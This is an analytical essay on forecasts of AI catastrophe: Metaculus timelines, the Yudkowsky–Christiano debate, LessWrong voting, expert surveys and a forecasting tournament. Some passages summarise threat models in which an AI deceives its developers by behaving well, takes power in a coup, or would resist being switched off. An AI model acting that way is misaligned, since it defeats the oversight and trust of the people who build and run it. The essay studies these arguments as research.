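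Copying can also happen between sources. A forecaster may read an essay that cites Metaculus' median as part of its case for short timelines, and move their own forecast earlier. If members of Samotsvety looked at Metaculus before making their own estimates, Metaculus influenced Epoch's review by more than its weight of 0.23. Copying can help, though, since a person who knows little about AI will usually forecast better by moving towards the group.

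### The trend and the level

Many people who distrust the dates still take the direction of change seriously. If forecasters always expect AGI ten years too early, a move from 2060 to 2040 is still a change of 20 years, because the error cancels out. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this argument with evidence from outside Metaculus. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The two medians were 69 years apart in the later survey, and a change of wording could shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. The dates therefore depend heavily on what people are asked, but they moved earlier under both definitions. Forecasts from models based on computing power also moved earlier.

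This is good evidence that informed opinion changed, but weaker evidence about AI itself. The methods are less independent than they look, because researchers, modellers and Metaculus users saw the same new systems and read much of the same commentary. Still, a change from 2070 to the early 2030s matters to someone choosing a career or a grant, even if the exact year is wrong.

The argument also assumes that the error stays constant, which is doubtful over short periods. Metaculus listed about 1,700 forecasters on the weak question in June 2026 and about 1,800 in July, while the median date moved earlier by more than nine months. If a hundred newcomers had all forecast after everyone else's latest update, they would have held about 70% of the weight, and the median could have moved that much even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. The general question's median moved from April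 2030 to June 2033 and back to November 2030 within 17 months. Someone who checked only at the beginning and the end would have seen a delay of seven months.

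## 2022 and 2023: opposed posts at the top, and a separate vote for agreement

In the spring of 2022, while Metaculus forecasters were moving their dates for AGI earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers that humanity would almost certainly not survive it. His post, published on April Fools' Day, announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He wrote that people were not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so they should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

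He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that humanity survives, and anything that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second gain is more than 160 times as large in probability. If two projects have known effects on p, they rank in the same order by log odds as by probability. The effect of using log odds is mainly emotional, since people who expect to fail can still see that their work matters.

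Yudkowsky also warned against relying entirely on unlikely good luck. Someone who says "if that's true we're doomed anyway, so I'll assume it's false" will probably say it again at the next obstacle. After four such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, they are planning for a world with a probability of 0.16%.

Readers were unsure how much of this was a joke. A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. MIRI's staff were pessimistic to different degrees. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, the five researchers who replied put the chance of a bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

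Jeffrey Ladish replied four days later with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In card games, an "out" is a card that could still rescue a losing hand. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds, but he found the slogan depressing and thought it would make him less effective.

### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply

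The April post asserted that the situation was hopeless but did not argue for this in much detail. Yudkowsky supplied the arguments on 5 June in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than 40 numbered points. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

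His main argument is roughly that soon after one developer can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to. The first developer would therefore have to use its AI to stop the rest, which Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act". His example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, though he said he didn't advocate that. He argued that an AI strong enough for such an act would also be strong enough to kill everyone. Developers can only train safely on weaker systems, so they would have to hope that good behaviour carries over to the stronger one.

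Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new tasks without the goal it was trained for, as he thought had happened with humans. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but once they became intelligent they invented contraception, and they used their abilities for new tasks such as landing on the Moon. He argued that if the same thing happened with a lethal AI, there would be no second attempt.

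Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. The agreements are substantial. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from people, possibly in an abrupt coup. He thought no existing plan for alignment was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He even endorsed the advice to maximise log odds. The main conflicts were these:

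| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| What can people learn before the first dangerous system? | Many of the worst problems won't appear in weaker systems | A lot, though nothing will force developers to use it |
| How could the danger end? | One decisive act by a powerful AI | Many smaller contributions, including AI help with alignment research |
| How will abilities grow? | Probably in sharp jumps | Fast, but with slightly weaker systems always coming first |
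| Can people check an AI's plans? | Not if the plans are powerful enough to matter | Probably, since checking is usually much easier than inventing |
| What does evolution show? | It is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and the goal was lost | Little, because developers can steer training as animal breeders steer breeding |

The first row matters most, because Yudkowsky's pessimism depends heavily on having only one try. One of his arguments concerns an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about midway through the series of alignment problems, around half of them will show up only after the AI has begun hiding things. Christiano answered that this hardly changes the overall odds, because developers who fail to solve deception will die from that failure, and those who solve it can then study the remaining problems without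 the AI hiding them. Christiano's answer works if there is time to study those problems, and if solving deception in a weak system also solves it in a stronger one, which Yudkowsky doubted.

Christiano's point about evolution was a thought experiment, like many of Yudkowsky's. He imagined people breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, and he expected the humans they bred to be quite friendly, at least within the present range of human behaviour. A researcher who agreed with almost everything else in the reply was unsure about this point.

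Much of the disagreement was about confidence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but drew conclusions far stronger than his arguments supported. He asked Yudkowsky to make predictions that would test whose intuitions were better. But Christiano's own disagreements were "mostly stated without argument", and he withdrew part of one when a commenter questioned it. He had written that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete while it was still worse than people in many important ways, and he conceded that this was probably wrong.

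### 905 points against 887

In a 2025 copy of LessWrong's list of posts from 2022, *AGI Ruin* has 905 points, Christiano's reply has 887, and the next highest post has 674. Members also put *AGI Ruin* and the reply in the top three of the annual review.

The two posts' scores don't show whether the site was evenly divided. Suppose every vote were worth one point. Both posts would score 900 if the same 900 people upvoted both, or if 900 people upvoted only Yudkowsky's and a different 900 upvoted only Christiano's. The voters might all be undecided in the first case, but they would form two opposed camps in the second. The real votes also differed in weight, and some were negative.

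Even a vote for one post would be hard to interpret. An upvote for Christiano's post could express approval of the 19 agreements or the 27 disagreements, or relief that somebody had finally written them down. People could also upvote Yudkowsky's list because it conveniently summarized views they wanted to argue with.

In the 2025 copy, "Death With Dignity" had 545 comments and 338 points, or about 161 comments for every 100 points. *AGI Ruin* had 701 comments, about 77 for every 100 points, and Christiano's reply had 220, about 25 for every 100. Yudkowsky's posts probably started more arguments relative to their points than Christiano's reply did, though some of the comments were questions or jokes.

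Voters scored a detailed critique of the founder's reasoning almost as highly as the reasoning itself. But Christiano, like Holden Karnofsky in 2012, was already well known, and a critique by an unknown writer might have scored lower.

### How far to trust Yudkowsky

On the same day as Christiano's reply, Ben Garfinkel asked in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) how far people should adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities because of who he was. Garfinkel thought "Death With Dignity" had caused a big reaction without offering significant new arguments, and he couldn't imagine the same post having nearly as much effect under another author's name. He worried that excessive fear would make newcomers anxious, damage the community's reputation and lead funders to neglect other risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle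 single-digit percentage.

Garfinkel collected examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident predictions:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
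- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rewrite its own code and take off. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had stressed more.

He added two arguments that he thought Yudkowsky had overrated, and complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

The first two examples are the most useful, because their dates have passed. They are also very old, and Garfinkel said openly that he had cherry-picked the whole set. One commenter objected that he had presented gradual AI progress as the settled view of alignment researchers, when many still expected a sudden jump. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't supported his main claim well enough, which was that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has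 thought about AI risk for a long time. He said he might drop one of the examples. But he stood by the pattern, and by the view that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is. That person may be attached to the idea, and may have been early partly because they were overconfident.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the main reply. He agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he thought pioneers would always have mixed records, while cautious people looked reliable because they had never made a big claim. He thought people should defer to someone like Yudkowsky mainly on which arguments to take seriously, and much less on exact probabilities.

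Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that probabilities matter a great deal to anyone with money to spend. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic is only useful in worlds that AI doesn't destroy. The same work is worth 5,000 times as much if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, which leaves one world in two, than if it is 99.99%, which leaves one in 10,000. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and someone who knew Yudkowsky's views doubted it.

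Ngo tried a calculation of his own. He imagined funding an organisation whose value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were right. Yudkowsky might give them a 90% chance and Ngo 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the total weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about double Ngo's own figure, and he thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in grantmaking. Shah called it a crazy way to compare projects. Two people who are 70% and 50% sure that a deworming charity works may still disagree enormously about how much good it does.

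The two ended up closer together. Ngo's considered proposal was to give each worldview a share of the available resources and let it pursue its own best plans, so that nobody had to average the probabilities. Shah thought this was reasonable, but pointed out that the shares would matter as much as the probabilities had. Cutting Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of the resources, so people would still need to answer Garfinkel's question about how much to trust Yudkowsky.

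Ngo had downvoted Garfinkel's post because he thought its claims were too strong and its method was bad, although he shared Garfinkel's concern about excessive deference. Readers who saw only the score could not distinguish his downvote from one by someone who thought Yudkowsky was right about everything.

### A second vote, for comments only

On 24 June 2022, five days after those two posts, LessWrong added a separate vote for agreement to comments, but not to posts. The existing vote still determined a comment's karma. Each vote can be positive or negative, normal or strong, or left blank, which makes 25 combinations. Strong votes of both kinds carry more weight when the voter has more karma. But agreement votes don't affect a comment's position on the page or its author's karma, so a person can defend an unpopular view without losing voting power.

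The EA Forum adopted the system that September. Its staff had planned to test it first on threads where authors asked for it, but the trial went slowly and they felt they were wasting a good tool. One user protested that they could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment while wanting more people to see it. Other users upvoted the protest and marked that they disagreed, and one pointed out that the protest was itself a good example of such a comment. The user enjoyed the irony, but still expected their own karma and agreement votes to match in the vast majority of cases.

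On LessWrong, the writer Duncan Sabien disliked the new vote more strongly. When one of his comments had +8 karma and −9 agreement, he couldn't tell whether people thought it was good but wrong, or whether two different groups had voted. It made him want to stop commenting. His confusion was reasonable, because an agreement score of −9 can come from nine people casting normal one-point votes or from one person with 10,000 karma casting a strong vote. The GreaterWrong site avoids part of this problem by showing how many people voted each way. In one example it showed ten votes to one, while the weighted total was 19.

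One reader had often written a reply because there was no quicker way to disagree, and feared that a disagreement vote would now satisfy the urge. Another thought agreement should affect a comment's position. That objection has some force in a thread that asks a factual question, where readers mostly want the right answer at the top. In a debate, however, ranking by agreement would push minority views down the page.

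Posts got no agreement vote, and several users asked why not. A long post makes many claims, so it is unclear which of them a vote would refer to. A reader of *AGI Ruin* might accept 35 of its points, reject five and still think humanity will probably survive, and could not express that opinion by voting either "agree" or "disagree". Comments can have the same problem, but they are usually short. One EA Forum user suggested that authors could name a central claim for readers to vote on. LessWrong has since added reactions that readers can attach to a particular passage of a comment. These are more precise than a vote on the whole comment, but they don't produce a single total.

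Neither forum appears to have published a measurement of what the second vote changed. One LessWrong commenter predicted that the two scores would nearly always point the same way, and offered to bet on it. Anyone could check that from the public scores, but it wouldn't show whether the second vote protects the karma of comments that people disagree with. To test that, a forum would need to compare those comments' karma with and without the second vote. There is no record of who disagreed before June 2022, but a forum could still run the experiment by hiding the second button on a random half of new threads and asking a separate group of readers which comments they agreed with.

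### Eight researchers, claim by claim

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated how much they agreed or disagreed with each of Yudkowsky's arguments in *AGI Ruin*. Neither the karma vote nor the agreement vote could record opinions on individual arguments in this way. Victoria Krakovna published the ratings with the team's comments.

The eight mostly agreed that human ability is not a natural limit for AI and that a misaligned superintelligence could take over. They thought the period of danger had to end somehow, but mostly rejected the claim that a few people would have to end it with one dramatic step, or "pivotal act". They were divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, and over whether many new abilities would arrive at once.

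These answers show where people disagreed, which a score of 905 points does not. The eight were closer to Yudkowsky on what a misaligned superintelligence could do and to Christiano on how people might avoid building one. But people often agreed with an argument as stated and not with how much danger it implied, and the exercise had the weakness of combining both in a single rating. A reader can also agree with each step of an argument and still doubt its conclusion. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and a reader gives each an 80% chance, the reader should give the conclusion only a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

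Eight people from one company are a poor sample of the field. They answered anonymously, and each row is sorted by rating, so nobody can trace one person's opinions from claim to claim. In the 2025 copy of the list, the post has 395 points and 37 comments. Readers can learn far more from it about what researchers believed than from the two posts with more than twice its score, but few people get excited about a reference table.

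### Was optimism buried?

In April 2022 an anonymous commenter complained that people did much better on LessWrong by promoting concern about AI risk than by dismissing it, and wanted to hide karma from everyone except moderators. If the complaint was right, a long post arguing that Yudkowsky was far too pessimistic should have received little karma.

In March 2023, Quintin Pope published a response to an interview in which Yudkowsky had said that everyone was going to die. Pope attacked the comparison between AI training and evolution in particular. He argued that evolution shaped the way people learn but did not directly train each person's values, whereas developers train an AI's behaviour directly. He concluded that how a child comes to care about things is a better guide to AI than how a species drifts away from reproducing. The post collected more than 300 points on LessWrong, well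 above the great majority of posts there.

There were other exceptions. Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, from October 2022, had 370 points in the 2025 copy. A May 2022 post that overlapped with Garfinkel's critique, warning people not to boast about forecasting records they didn't have, had 331. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, from April 2023, had a lower score, 110 points, in a 2024 copy of the links to Garfinkel's post.

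The same list includes *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, an August 2023 post that stood at −32 on LessWrong and +47 on the EA Forum. The 79-point gap suggests that LessWrong's voters were less tolerant of an attack on their founder. But most of the post was about consciousness, decision theory and animals, and its title insulted him, so it is a poor test of how voters treated optimism about AI. The posts by Pope and Grace are not ideal tests either, because both writers were already known on the site. A fairer test would be to search the low-scoring posts for good optimistic arguments by unknown authors, but the lists of popular posts leave those out.

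Some objections were never posted, so nobody could vote on them. In the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, one researcher mentioned having privately written a similar list when *AGI Ruin* appeared. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and said that people who disagreed with him needed to start talking. Another reader told him that most people took his posts to mean that, because they weren't him, they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution.

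A third commenter did have an optimistic theory. The commenter argued that children reliably come to care about real things such as dogs and other people, so a learning process must be able to produce goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky had said nobody knew how to do this with AI. Someone replied that developers need to choose what an AI cares about, which nobody does for a child. The commenter estimated that the theory had made sense to perhaps ten people so far, and was holding back a longer document on it for fear that a weak first version would put people off the idea for good.

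## 2016 to 2026: surveys and tournaments on the risk of catastrophe

People in AI safety were used to stating probabilities, so Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah could argue about how much weight Yudkowsky's deserved. The first LessWrong survey, in 2009, had included a question about the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is now usually called P(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. A number is quick to say, fits in a headline and shows roughly where someone stands. Words are often vaguer. For example, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a person could sign it with a P(doom) of 2% or 90%.

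*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of possible harms from AI, lists eleven well-known people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The review's sources for these estimates include Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

### What counts as doom

The people on such lists were often answering different questions. Paul Christiano is listed at 46%, his 2023 guess at the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its own future within ten years of building very powerful AI. The explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes two lower guesses of his: 20% that most humans die within the same ten years, and 22% that AI takes over. A writer could fairly quote Christiano and make him sound either moderate or alarmed,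 depending on which guess they chose.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Ben Garfinkel put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, but the same explainer lists his estimate for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 as only 0.4%.

Conditions are easier to miss. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote *On green*, broke the danger into steps. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically by 2070, and then 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so. Given both, he put 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and then 65% on some of these systems seeking power and causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage:

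0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Someone with the same beliefs who takes the first step for granted would say 21%. Carlsmith's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 was a separate figure, 5%.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

A survey at least gives everyone the same wording. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two leading conferences. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. About 15% of those they reached took part, giving 2,778 respondents.

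One question asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Another asked directly for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It came in three versions, which the researchers assigned at random:

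| What the question asked about | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| The same as the second row, but within 100 years | – | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

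The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Despite the median of 5%, 68% of researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

In both years, people asked about losing control of AI (the third row) gave a median twice as high as people asked about a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. A specific story probably made the danger easier to imagine. Answers also cluster at round numbers, which exaggerates the gap between the medians, and the means differ by only three to five points.

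Wording had a larger effect on dates. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

The most extreme example comes from a study of the public that accompanied the forecasting tournament described below. When asked for a percentage, participants gave a median of 5% for the risk of extinction. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million when the researchers first listed the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and had people answer in the form "1 in X". If machine-learning researchers respond similarly, their 5% might mean little more than "small but not zero".

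Grace replied in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something tiny. She pointed out that only one study had found the lightning effect and nobody knows which of the two answers is more accurate. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that people were rounding up. It is less reassuring about people who had no settled probability until they were asked, and Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent.

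### The 85% who did not answer

Another common objection is that worried researchers were more eager to take part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any questions in 2023 finished the survey. Grace also calculated a worst case, which assumed that the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, and the medians were still 5%.

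That leaves the people who never started. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. If 48% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted would be

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 48% ≈ 49.5%,

and the median would drop below 5%. A gap of ten percentage points between those who answered and those who didn't would therefore be enough to change the headline figure, though perhaps only to 3% or 4%. It would take a far bigger gap to show that hardly any AI researchers take the risk seriously.

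Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Concern about AI can hardly have drawn them to the survey. Researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher risks when they did, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result. But some people may have stayed away because they disliked the survey itself. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Two of the twelve who replied wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that attitude is.

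She is more worried about what respondents had in mind. "Disempowerment" could include futures in which nobody dies, and some written answers mentioned disasters other than extinction. The surveys therefore don't give a separate probability that everyone will die.

### People who work on AI risk

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) gives median answers of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

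These numbers are four to six times the 5% that AI Impacts got, but the questions were broader, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been even if humanity survives. The wording also confused people. A commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* imagined ten thousand top researchers working on technical safety for 200 years, and thought they would soon turn to moral philosophy and governance because those would be the biggest problems left. That makes it hard to say which disasters more technical research would have prevented.

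One reader was puzzled that the risk estimates in Bensinger's survey were higher than those in earlier surveys of similar people. Bensinger had suggested that some respondents might have anchored on a forum discussion of the subject, or wanted to please a survey author they knew was worried.

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The simplest explanation for such high estimates is that people who think AI is probably harmless seldom make a career of preventing harm from it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) made this point, and added that people concerned with AI's present harms would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

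People who attend events on AI risk are also a self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The survey was more than two years newer than the AI Impacts one and worded slightly differently, but neither difference seems likely to explain a tenfold gap between the results.

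Selection effects don't show that the worried groups are wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. They might become more worried if they read the arguments, or they might have skipped the arguments because they found the worry silly. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to have people who disagree explain their reasoning to one another and see whose views change.

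### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments before settling on an answer. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations.

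Answers to questions about the years beyond 2030 would come too late for ordinary scoring, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for them. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored well if they came close. The hope is that someone trying to predict careful people will think carefully too. But the method also rewards knowing how the group thinks, rather like the party game to which Czynski compared weighted voting on LessWrong.

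Rose Hadshar and the institute reported these median forecasts of disasters caused by AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 10% of people die within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

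Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the expert figures here are theirs. They thought extinction by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In one part of the argument, some forecasters doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down millions of people in remote places, while others argued that it could use engineered diseases or would have a motive to stop people from switching it off.

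Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that after four months neither side had materially moved the other, although both had a reason to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then picked 22 people who disagreed especially sharply and had them search for the questions most likely to change their minds by 2030. The institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, strictly defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the institute used a looser definition, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' estimate rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

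In both groups, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of the risk. This seems to be only weak support for the sceptics, because superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together, and the top fifth of the AI experts was just five people.

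Participants received a list of previous estimates, including expert surveys, so their forecasts were not independent of earlier ones. Hadshar's account of the timelines questions quotes one team that thought it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people such as Ajeya Cotra and to the Metaculus community, because they had thought hard about the question.

Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent disasters, both camps gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. The superforecasters may have thought that nuclear risk already got more attention. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on such efforts, they put nuclear war first in their final answer.

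### Scoring the short-range questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025):

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
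|---|---:|---:|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, though not well. The questions provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would, because the same rapid improvement in language models affected them all. Across all 38 questions, which included the price of hydrogen and the number of nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

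The experts' being right on the short-range questions does not show that they were right about extinction. A forecaster who expects AI to win a mathematics medal would expect extinction only if they also believed that AI will soon become far more powerful and that powerful AI would kill everyone. The short-range questions come close to testing the first of these beliefs but barely test the second.

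A survey after the tournament suggests that superforecasters would still be much less worried than AI experts about the results of AI progress even if they completely accepted the experts' view of that progress. Among those who took the survey, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, a ninefold gap. The institute then asked them to assume that AGI, roughly defined as cheap AI that could replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. The medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold gap. The comparison is imperfect because the second question did not say that AI had to be the cause.

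The institute also found almost no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. This counts against using the accuracy scores to dismiss either the worried forecasters or the calm ones.

People with much higher estimates of the risk can forecast near-term progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But the group was forecasting only about a year ahead, while the tournament's superforecasters had to forecast almost three years ahead, and did so before ChatGPT was released.

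More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

### A panel that keeps answering

A tournament in 2022 could not show how opinions changed as AI improved, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that it surveys regularly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth round, held in May and June 2026.

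The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. This time the institute asked for separate estimates depending on how AI develops by 2030. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work.

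Separate estimates for rapid and slow progress are more useful than a single P(doom), because readers can weight them by their own view of progress. Ignoring the scenarios in between, someone who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. A three-in-four chance would give 8%. The tournament's AI experts gave an unconditional estimate of 12%, but they were a different and smaller group, so the two results don't show that experts have become less worried.

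The usual order of the groups reversed for a smaller disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to cause serious harm, and their doubts are mostly about extinction-scale harm.

### What people quoted

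Many writers repeated the AI Impacts median, with varying amounts of detail. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gave the 2022 figure of 5% and quoted the outcome it referred to, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It credited the estimate to 738 experts, although only 559 had answered that question.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The range is accurate, but the sentence doesn't explain that it comes from differently worded questions. The next sentence cites a poll in which 46% of *Live Science* readers wanted AI development halted because of existential risks. Someone reading the paper could easily take the researchers' estimates and the magazine poll for the same kind of evidence.

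*The AI Risk Spectrum* reported a mean of 14.4% for "extinction risk within 100 years". The question also covered severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Using the mean nearly tripled the figure, and leaving out disempowerment made it sound worse. An EA Forum user similarly cited the mean of 16.2% as a more up-to-date alternative to the tournament's forecasts, but did mention disempowerment. The mean is a legitimate average, so neither choice was dishonest.

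A critic of the tournament wrote on the EA Forum that its superforecasters had predicted "only a 1% chance of AI extinction", and called this ludicrous. The critic had overstated their estimate for AI, which was 0.38%. The 1% figure was their estimate for extinction from all causes.

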